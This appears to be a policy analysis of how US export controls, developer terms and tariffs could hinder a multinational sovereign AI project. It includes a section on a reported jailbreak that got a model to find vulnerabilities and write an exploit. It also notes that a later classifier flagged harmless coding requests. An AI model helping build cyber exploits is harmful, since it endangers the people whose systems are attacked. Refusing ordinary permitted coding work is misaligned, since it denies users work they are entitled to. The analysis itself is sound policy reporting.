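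The terms still favour American owners. Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, can send chips to their Emirati sites without a licence and with no expiry date. G42 and its affiliate Core42 have the same access only until 6 April 2027, when they must apply again unless they have become American companies by then. Emirati government agencies can also buy freely, but this does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). Anyone else can apply to the commerce secretary, who consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and is supposed to decide within 30 days.

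BIS also guards against diversion to China. It keeps an export-control officer in the UAE, and it praised the Emirati government for building its own system of trade controls. Approved buyers must still follow all US restrictions on particular uses and users, which since November include the limit on serving Chinese firms.

These terms would suit the sovereign project badly. Leicht wants a company owned mainly by treasuries, and in the UAE such a company would be excluded as a state-owned corporation. Governments could not avoid this by buying the chips and lending them out, because the exemption requires every end user to have approval. Becoming an American company to keep its supply would defeat the project's purpose.

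Allies such as Germany and Canada start from a better position than the UAE did, because they would be bargaining to keep access that the UAE had yet to win, and American officials had long worried about the UAE's links to China. But they would find it hard to copy the UAE's promises of investment, which a monarchy with a large sovereign wealth fund can make much faster than two dozen parliaments can. The US also asked the UAE, a close military partner, for American ownership of its main AI companies. A coalition that wanted chips in order to depend less on America could hardly expect easier terms.

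BIS moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most favourable treatment, which would normally have freed it from the chip controls, but added a clause that kept those controls for the UAE by name. An ally's general status therefore guarantees little, because the same clause could quickly be drafted for any member of the coalition.

### Why Washington sells chips to China, and whether that protects an ally

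Washington allows chip sales to China, its main rival, so it may seem unlikely to refuse chips to allies. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, then the company's second-best class of chip. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

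The permission requires exporters to show, among other things, that American customers are not waiting for the same chips and will not lose factory capacity to the order. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register text, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. In March Alper and Nellis reported that security requirements had held up the shipments and might persuade China not to buy.

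Leicht gives two explanations for the policy. Officials fear that a total ban would push China to develop its own chips sooner. The less official explanation is that Nvidia wants revenue from many customers.

Washington's fear of creating a competitor gives the coalition little protection. Europe, Japan and South Korea have much of the machinery and memory needed for an AI chip industry, but they have no company close to replacing Nvidia and would not produce one within the project's four years. As Leicht himself points out, if Washington considers only the risk of a rival supply chain, it could reasonably sell to China and refuse its allies.

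Nvidia's commercial interest carries over better, and Leicht calls it the coalition's strongest asset. He hopes the company would lobby for the project, as it has for sales to China. He also argues that a chip does no direct harm in the way a frontier model might, so officials would have to believe in the project before they feared its hardware. But he wrote this in June. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, days before the new export rule appeared. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written that rule and directed its release. Nvidia surely still has influence, but relying on one company's standing in Washington looks riskier than it did in the summer.

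If lobbying succeeded and the project received the terms given to China, it would get older chips, and only after American customers had theirs. An H200 performs about 1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, compared with 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for a Blackwell chip. Three million H200s would give the project less than half of the computing power that Leicht budgeted for, and use more electricity for the same work.

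### What the project could train after a cutoff

A block on sales would leave the project with the chips it had already received. If deliveries ran evenly from launch, that would be 375,000 at month 6 and 750,000 at month 12. The amount of training they could do follows from a simple formula:

C = N × F × u × t

Here C is the total number of arithmetic operations, N the number of chips, F the operations each can perform per second, u the share of that speed achieved in practice, and t the time in seconds. The estimates below take F as 2.25 × 10¹⁵, u as 40 per cent and t as 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. For 375,000 chips this gives:

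375,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁷ operations

The table uses the same formula for other cases. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer uses an older generation of Nvidia chips, so its figure is based on an assumed speed of about 1 × 10¹⁵.

| Hardware | Chips | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter supercomputer | 24,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| One EU gigafactory at minimum size | 100,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ |
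| Project, deliveries from month 9, block at month 12 | 231,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Project, even deliveries, block at month 6 | 375,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| All seven EU gigafactories at minimum size | 700,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Project, even deliveries, block at month 12 | 750,000 | 5.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Project, complete | 3 million | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |

Even the assumption that deliveries start at launch is optimistic, since the first large shipments may not arrive until around month 9. In that case, a block at month 6 would leave the project with no chips of its own, and one at month 12 would leave it with about 231,000. Whether the project could survive a block depends mostly on the delivery dates, which the coalition could bring forward by paying suppliers for an earlier place in the queue.

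The chips would also need electricity. On Leicht's figures, a stock of 750,000 would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, more than he expects any one host to provide in the first year. Many of the chips might therefore still be in a warehouse at month 12, and the project could use those only for training in later years.

Comparing these figures with frontier models takes some guesswork, because the American companies rarely publish how much computing they use. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If that number grew about fourfold a year, the largest runs would use roughly 2 × 10²⁷ operations at the end of 2026, 8 × 10²⁷ at the end of 2027 and 3 × 10²⁸ at the end of 2028. The uncertainty grows with each year, and the 2028 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

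On those assumptions, a project that launched in January 2027 and lost its chip supply after a year could do about 70 per cent of the computing in a frontier training run of that time, if all 750,000 chips were running and it used them all for a single 100-day run. Another six weeks of training would make up the rest. A year later, the same hardware could do in 100 days less than a fifth of the computing in a frontier run.

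However, no developer can use all its chips for one training run. Leicht stresses that a frontier lab also needs computing power for experiments and for its own coding agents. If a third of the chips went to the final run, a stock of 750,000 would provide 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, about the estimated size of a frontier run today. A stock of 231,000 would provide 6 × 10²⁶, close to the largest runs of 2025. Better training methods would achieve more with each operation, but American labs would have them too, probably sooner.

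So a block at month 12 might not stop the project from training a respectable first model, but the project could not keep up afterwards, and keeping up is the purpose of spending $500 billion. The coalition would end up with roughly the "fast follower" that Leicht rejects, at a far higher price than if it had planned for one. US officials who understood this could wait longer than he fears and still do great damage.

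The planned European gigafactories would be a limited backup for the project. Together they would hold nearly as many chips as the project would have after a year of evenly spaced deliveries, but the first sites are not due to run until about mid-2028, and they would also depend on Nvidia chips subject to US export law. If Washington blocked European orders in general, the coalition would lose this backup as well as the project. If it blocked only the project's orders, governments would have more reason to share the gigafactories with the project.

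### Keeping the installed chips running

Washington cannot easily switch off chips already in a European data centre, and it has tended to leave such chips alone. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators that, "until further notice", its clarification of the licensing rules did not require them to stop using or servicing hardware they already had. The November rule is stricter for sites that were already serving Chinese firms, which must obtain a licence within 90 days. However, the penalty it mentions is "future export restrictions", which would have little effect on a buyer that Washington had already cut off.

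The legal risk is greater for chips that change hands. BIS wrote the November control to cover hardware after its first sale, so it can apply when someone puts an installed chip to a new use, even if they had no part in buying it. A similar control aimed at the project would complicate Leicht's plan to take over state supercomputers or move chips between members. American officials could not seize machines in Jülich or Montreal, but they could fine the companies that supplied, moved or maintained them, and most companies able to do that work have business in the United States.

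The hardware would gradually wear out. If five per cent of the chips failed beyond repair each year, a stock of 750,000 would shrink to about 640,000 after three years. The project could keep going by setting aside spares before any block and taking parts from failed machines. Networking equipment might cause more trouble than the processors, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and Nvidia sells much of the equipment that connects them.

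Software would degrade more slowly. American controls on advanced chips also cover related software and technical information, so a block could stop updates and engineering support as well as deliveries. Installed versions would keep working, but the project would have to fix faults and security holes itself, without access to Nvidia's private code. This would take some of its best engineers just when it was short of them. In the first two years, wear and missing updates would still harm the project less than the loss of new chips.

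### Buying from someone else

The obvious replacements for Nvidia are also American. AMD sells comparable processors, and Google and Amazon design their own. A coalition that bought from several of these companies would be better protected against shortages and high prices, but BIS could block exports from all of them with one rule. Renting computing power abroad would also offer limited relief, since the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

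Chips designed inside the coalition would also be subject to American law. South Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI already sell AI processors, mostly for running finished models. If a new design were powerful enough for frontier training, the foreign direct product rule would normally cover it, because the factory would use American equipment. TSMC and other manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and so subject to control, unless they can show otherwise. The November rule made that presumption harder to rebut for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

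Samsung could in principle make such chips in South Korea and ignore an American order. It would risk losing the American tools and parts on which its factories depend, so the South Korean government would have to value the project more than one of the country's largest companies. A new processor also takes years to design, and developers would need to rewrite and test much of their training software before they could use the processors in large numbers. These processors could not replace the missing Nvidia chips in the early phase, but a coalition that started developing them when the project launched might have a modest second source by the fourth year.

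China is the only country with a large AI chip industry that does not depend on Washington's permission. Huawei's processors are less capable than Nvidia's best, and Chinese developers want most of the chips its suppliers can make. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American export law. A coalition that used them would also give Washington the security argument it had so far lacked, and would probably lose several members.

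## AI coding agents: the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Coding agents, unlike installed chips, run on servers that the American developer or its cloud partners control, so a customer who loses access has nothing left to use. The US government has forced a developer to cut access once, in June 2026. That case is the closest precedent for what a coalition fears, although the government wasn't targeting a sovereign project.

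### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. This one required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'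 nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption applied only to Mythos 5. It restored access to the model for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

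The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 as quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company was still discussing their access with the government on the day the controls ended.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

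### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

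Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. The partner was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit.

Anthropic also objected to the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

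Anthropic's account has more technical detail, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government let the same model return. This modest remedy suggests a narrow flaw, but it also fits Sacks's claim that the administration had asked for a fix from the start.

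Politics probably played some part in the order. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. A sovereign project could therefore lose its best coding agent because of a dispute between its American supplier and the Pentagon, even if its own relations with Washington were good.

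The restored model was also slightly worse for programmers. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that flagged requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

### Allied protests

The European Commission responded within two days that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". Despite this anger, the Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still off, evidently because it thought Europe would be worse off staying out.

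In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued that the lawmakers had misread the order. It may have been a legitimate security measure or a disproportionate one, he wrote, but it was not a deliberate move against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, but the mechanism matters more to a customer planning ahead. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that an administrative order can now end access to a commercial model at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy in the contract. Companies had planned for suppliers that failed, but not for a working supplier that had to obey its government.

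Competitors used the order to promote their own models. The Chinese developer Z.ai released a downloadable model the next day and advertised its borderless access, and Japan's Sakana marketed a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reported.

The order may also have helped the coalition recruit. It barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they were helping to build, and Leicht's plan relies on hiring those researchers. Rozenshtein warns that such controls would make it very hard for American labs to secure foreign talent. A second order restricting access by nationality might help the coalition's recruitment more than another billion dollars of pay.

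### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

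It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A model's parameters resemble the technology that export law usually covers, so sending them abroad would be a fairly ordinary export. But users of Fable 5 never receive the parameters. They send prompts and get answers, while the model stays on an American server. BIS had long held that providing remote access to software, like renting out computing power, was not an export, and companies had relied on this.

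Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model is probably not a release, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if the technology itself stays hidden.

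According to the essay, the government would probably reply that access gradually gives away some of what the developer built, because a rival can distil the model. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rules exclude finished programs. If that risk doesn't make releasing a program an export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model one.

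Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers may be controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a hacking tool already subject to export law. This theory would justify restricting dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

The military-intelligence provision is a poor fit for a sovereign project involving Germany and Canada, since it was written for other countries. The distillation argument applies more readily to such a project than to an ordinary user, because a customer that is openly training a rival model has the motive and the staff to learn from the answers it gets from Anthropic's models.

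Congress could remove much of the doubt about BIS's powers. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that it could also change how BIS interprets its powers over AI models. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter, and Mayer Brown treat that as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power.

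A court challenge would not help a project much in the week it lost access. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June, when the models had been off for 11 days. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified but complied at once. An American supplier of the project would almost certainly do the same, leaving the courts to decide months later whether it had been required to comply.

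### What controls apply at the end of 2026

Companies in allied countries now face no general licence requirement for using American frontier models. Commerce has lifted the June controls. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule also removed the export classification for model parameters that the diffusion rule had created. The November rule's limits on serving Chinese firms apply to chips, so BIS did not need to repeat the June claim that remote use of a model is an export.

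Washington now relies more on informal arrangements with the developers. An executive order of 2 June asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". In September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

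Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have accepted the government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. This would explain why Reiners found controls tightening in a year when the formal rules shrank. Washington could also use this right to hold the project back quietly, by keeping it off the list of early customers for each new model. The project would then have access only to models that had reached general release. There would be no order to challenge in court and perhaps no proof that anyone had made a decision.

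If Washington wanted a formal order, it could draft a much narrower one than June's. That order cut off Americans because Anthropic could not sort millions of users by nationality, but any developer can identify a single large corporate customer. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry. A letter naming only the project, however, would directly affect few other customers, and officials could leave it in force for years.

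The project would struggle to get round such a letter. American export rules count any company incorporated abroad as a foreign person, so hiring only American programmers would not help. Buying through an intermediary would not help either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for indirect uses as well, such as coding tools and automated workflows that call the model in the background.

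### When the developers refuse

The developers could also turn the project away without prompting from Washington, because they have little reason to help build a competitor. By 2025, the standard terms of the three largest all restricted the use of their models to build competing ones. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI's terms barred them from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini programming interface barred them from using the service to develop competing models.

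These clauses are mainly meant to prevent distillation, but their wording seems broad enough to cover software that an agent writes to train a rival's model. A project that exists to build a competing frontier model would struggle to argue that they don't apply. The limits also appear to be getting stricter. Leicht wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had limited the use of its most advanced models for frontier development, and that its competitors might follow.

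Anthropic has enforced its terms against a much larger company than the project would be. Wired reported that in August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models, saying OpenAI's technical staff had broken the terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. Anthropic still allowed access for safety tests and performance comparisons.

A developer could probably tell what the project was doing. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and the prompts of a company training a frontier model would be easy to recognise. A developer could also restrict the service without ending the contract. Fable 5 already passes some security-related requests to a weaker model. If a developer did the same with requests about training large models, the project could still use the agent for its payroll system but not for training its own model.

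Still, a customer with something to offer can negotiate the standard terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models and also sell Anthropic's through their cloud services. They bring computing power and customers, which Anthropic needs. The project would initially bring $3 billion, which would be useful to a leading lab but not hard to refuse.

Leicht hopes that OpenAI might sell the project a large contract to look less hostile to competitors than Anthropic does. He also suggests that the coalition could offer to run some of the foreign agents on its own chips, which would give a developer extra capacity. This could also protect the project, because a model running in Norway would not stop immediately if a developer in California revoked an account. A developer would probably insist on keeping technical control of its model's parameters, both to keep the ability to cut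 off access and to reduce the risk of theft.

A negotiated contract would at least settle the restrictions that come from the companies rather than the government. The project should get explicit written permission to use agents for frontier development, ideally from two suppliers, before it hires several thousand people whose work depends on those agents. If all the companies refused to sell, competition authorities might eventually act against them, but such cases usually take years.

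### How much agents speed up AI research

The damage from losing coding agents depends on how much they contribute to the work. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which uses its own models to build their successors. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined some of the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

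Anthropic's own figures show larger effects. According to Infobae's report on an October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

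These numbers measure different things. Writing 45 times as much code did not produce anything like 45 times the progress. Some of the extra code must be experiments that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and some is probably longer than it needs to be. The 26 per cent figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not be good judges of who led a piece of work. METR's estimate is closest to what a coalition wants to know, because it concerns how quickly the models improve, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

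METR's estimate also doesn't measure how fast Anthropic would be without agents. Anthropic's researchers already used AI in the earlier period, so the doubling partly compares good agents with worse ones. An established lab also has large clusters, a mature code base and unreleased models, while a new project would have none of these and would work with whatever agents it could buy. The new project might gain less from agents because its staff are still learning to work together, or more because it has so much standard software to write.

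In November Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This suggests that Anthropic, the company with the most data, did not think current agents had already transformed the pace of research. If it is right about the next models, a project launched in 2027 would depend on agents more than these figures suggest.

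### What a cutoff would cost in time

A simple formula, which engineers know as Amdahl's law, gives a rough idea of the delay:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents can accelerate, measured by how long it would take without them, and s is how many times faster they make it. Suppose that the project's 24-month plan assumes agents will do half the work five times as fast:

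1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

Without agents, the same plan would take 24 / 0.6 = 40 months. With weaker agents that gave only a threefold gain, it would take 40 × (0.5 + 0.5/3), or about 27 months. These values are illustrative. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, a situation closer to the threefold case. Only an order covering every American model, or a refusal by every developer, would come close to the 40-month case, and even then the project could turn to open-weight models.

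The result depends heavily on p:

| Share of work that agents accelerate | Fivefold gain, as planned | Threefold gain | No agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 months | 25 months | 32 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 80% | 24 months | 31 months | 67 months |

METR's estimate is some evidence that p is not small. Under the formula, the speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − p) however fast the agents are, so a doubling requires them to accelerate at least half the work. The true minimum could be lower, since METR attributed most, but not all, of the doubling to AI, or higher, since the comparison period already included some help from AI.

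Switching to weaker coding agents delays the project surprisingly little. In the middle case, dropping from a fivefold to a threefold gain adds less than three months, because a threefold gain already saves most of the time that agents can save. A coalition that can't get the best American agent should therefore still try hard to keep the second best.

An earlier cutoff would cause a longer delay. With p at 50 per cent, a complete cutoff at month 6 would push the end of the plan to month 36, and one at month 12 would push it to month 32. At month 18 the delay would be only four months, and the project might by then be close to having agents of its own. In a repeat of June's 19-day interruption, the project would lose only about eight days of progress if it had no agents at all, and about two if it could fall back on older models. The greater danger is that a coalition gets through a short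 interruption easily and concludes that it could handle a long one.

Agents are also worth much more to the project than they cost. On Leicht's figures, the senior researchers and technical corps would cost about $1 billion a month. Employing them for the extra 16 months of a 40-month plan would cost nearly $17 billion, more than five times the whole budget for foreign agents. The project could sensibly pay two or three times the going rate for a contract that was harder to cancel.

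### Whether computing power is the real constraint

These estimates may exaggerate the damage, because writing code is not always what slows AI research. Developers learn what works by training many smaller models, and each experiment occupies chips for hours or weeks. A faster programmer can't make them finish sooner. Anthropic's figures fit this objection, since the amount of code increased enormously while the rate of progress rose much less.

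The formula can account for some of this. Time spent waiting for experiments counts as work that agents don't accelerate, so a project short of chips would have a lower p. If p were 30 per cent, losing the agents altogether would add about eight months, half as much as in the middle case.

But the formula also assumes that tasks happen one after another, whereas a project would write software while builders put up its data centres. Suppose the software takes 15 months with agents and the first big cluster takes 20. Without agents, the software would take 25 months at the same ratio, but the project would lose only five months, because it would have spent five of the extra ten waiting for the cluster anyway. If the cluster took 25 months, as it easily could at the pace of the EU's gigafactories, losing agents would not delay the first large training run.

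This makes a cutoff of agents alone less serious in the first year than the 40-month figure implies. But slow construction is poor protection, and the project would also use its rented machines less well while it waited, since researchers would have fewer experiments ready to run and less time to improve their code. Efficient software matters more when chips are scarce. If losing agents cut the project's training speed from 40 to 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical maximum, it would lose a quarter of its effective computing power.

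Replacing the agents would also require chips. A hired agent runs on its developer's hardware, but an open-weight substitute would have to run on machines the project owns or rents, leaving less computing power for experiments. Cutting off both chips and agents would therefore do more damage than the separate estimates suggest, because the project would need its remaining chips to run the substitutes when it could no longer buy more.

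## Tariffs: the Greenland threat and the dispute over European digital rules

Tariffs would put pressure on the governments paying for the project, because their countries' carmakers, winegrowers and machine builders would lose American sales. They would have little direct effect on the project's own work, since the United States charges tariffs on imported goods and an AI developer in Europe or Canada would export almost no goods there. Since 2025, the United States has threatened European allies with tariffs once over Greenland and several times over the rules and taxes that apply to American technology companies.

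### The Greenland threat of January 2026

On 17 January 2026 President Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on goods from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain. It would start on 1 February and rise to 25 per cent on 1 June if there was no deal for "the Complete and Total purchase of Greenland", an autonomous Danish territory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

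All eight countries had sided with Denmark. JURIST's *Trump threatens tariffs over US control of Greenland* (2026) reported that forces from six of them had recently arrived in Greenland for exercises. Washington therefore chose its targets for their part in a joint European effort, not for their trade practices. It could choose targets from the founding members of an AI coalition in the same way.

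Trump made the threat in a social media post, without issuing an executive order. PMMI's *Trump threatens additional 10% tariffs on 8 EU member countries* (2026), a notice from an American packaging-industry association, pointed out that nobody knew which law he would use or whether the new tariff would be added to existing ones.

European politicians suspended work on approving a trade agreement with the United States. Governments discussed reviving a shelved list of tariffs on about €93 billion of American goods, and France wanted to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's law for joint countermeasures against economic pressure. The S&P 500 share index fell by about 2 per cent on 20 January, when American markets reopened after a Monday holiday.

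Trump dropped the threat the next day, after talks with NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, on what Trump called a "framework of a future deal". Shares then recovered part of their loss. The threat had lasted four days, and no one had paid the tariff.

The framework doesn't explain the reversal very well, since Denmark and Greenland both ruled out any change of sovereignty. The fall in share prices, the prospect of European retaliation and objections from both parties in Congress all came within a few days, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Markets probably had some effect, because Trump had also paused his global tariffs of April 2025 after bond markets reacted badly, as Almazora (2026) recalls in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*. The United States did eventually gain a larger military presence in Greenland under an agreement signed on 22 September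 2026, though a 1951 treaty already allowed American forces to operate there with Danish consent.

A coalition shouldn't assume that Washington would back down as quickly over AI. European governments could easily unite against the seizure of a member state's territory, but they disagree about whether a $500 billion AI developer is worth having. American politicians who objected to threatening Denmark might still want to protect American AI companies from a subsidised competitor.

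### Digital taxes and platform rules

The dispute over digital rules is a closer match than the Greenland threat, because it concerns how European governments treat American technology companies. Washington objects to digital services taxes, which some European countries charge on the local revenue of large online companies. It also objects to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the biggest platforms favour their own services, and its Digital Services Act, which covers social media. Early in 2025 the White House threatened tariffs over these taxes and rules, and over fines, in a memorandum, according to CEPA.

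In August 2025, days after the United States and the EU had published the terms of a trade deal, Trump threatened countries that kept digital taxes or rules with both extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. *US Considers Requiring Permits for Nvidia, AMD Global AI Chip Sales*, a Bloomberg article reposted by Nenni, mentioned the threat when the Commerce Department drafted its worldwide licensing rule in early 2026. Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst, disliked the idea of "potentially tying AI access to trade negotiations" and thought the draft made it possible.

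Chip limits and tariffs together would be worse for a sovereign project than either threat alone. The chip limits would delay the work, while the tariffs would give exporters a reason to demand that their governments settle. Washington could also present the dispute as one about taxes, without mentioning AI. ECFR's *Get over your X* describes a similar scenario in which American officials put chip orders from the EU's gigafactories on hold until the EU drops its "unfair" barriers to digital trade. The coalition might then be able to get its chips in exchange for concessions on unrelated rules, which some members would gladly make and others would refuse.

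In December 2025 the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, warned that European service companies could face fees or restrictions in the United States if the EU continued to enforce its digital rules. It named companies including SAP, Spotify, DHL and Mistral, the French AI developer that Leicht's project would buy. Unlike tariffs on goods, these measures could affect an AI company directly. But they would do little harm early on, when the project would have no mass market to lose.

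The dispute grew in June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine and champagne over France's 3 per cent digital tax, according to Feng (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 21 July American lawmakers urged him to open a trade investigation into both EU laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Two days later the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Trump announced an investigation the following day and promised substantial tariffs.

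The threats have had a modest effect on EU policy. CEPA describes the EU as alternating in early 2025 between threatening retaliation and hinting that it might weaken its rules. The EU also withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, though CEPA attributes the EU's wider effort to simplify AI rules partly to worries about competitiveness. By October 2026 the EU was considering a tax on all large companies, which would avoid singling out American ones. It still fined Google after 17 months of threats. This suggests tariffs can change the details of a European policy without ending it. An AI project might be easier to stop because it would need new money every year, whereas the digital laws were already in force and bring in money through fines.

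### Tariff laws after the Supreme Court's ruling

In peacetime, a president can impose tariffs only under powers Congress has delegated, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs* (2026) explains. In 2025 Trump relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which he used to set tariffs immediately and at whatever rate he chose. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs. According to Lawfare, the Act may still allow embargoes. But a complete ban on German goods would hurt American buyers so badly that few people would believe a threat to impose one.

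The main laws still available are slower or more limited.

| Law | Trigger | Limits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | "Large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits | 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it | None beyond the president's own finding |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | The Commerce Department finds that imports of a product threaten national security | No maximum rate or duration | Up to 270 days for the investigation, then up to 90 for the president to decide |
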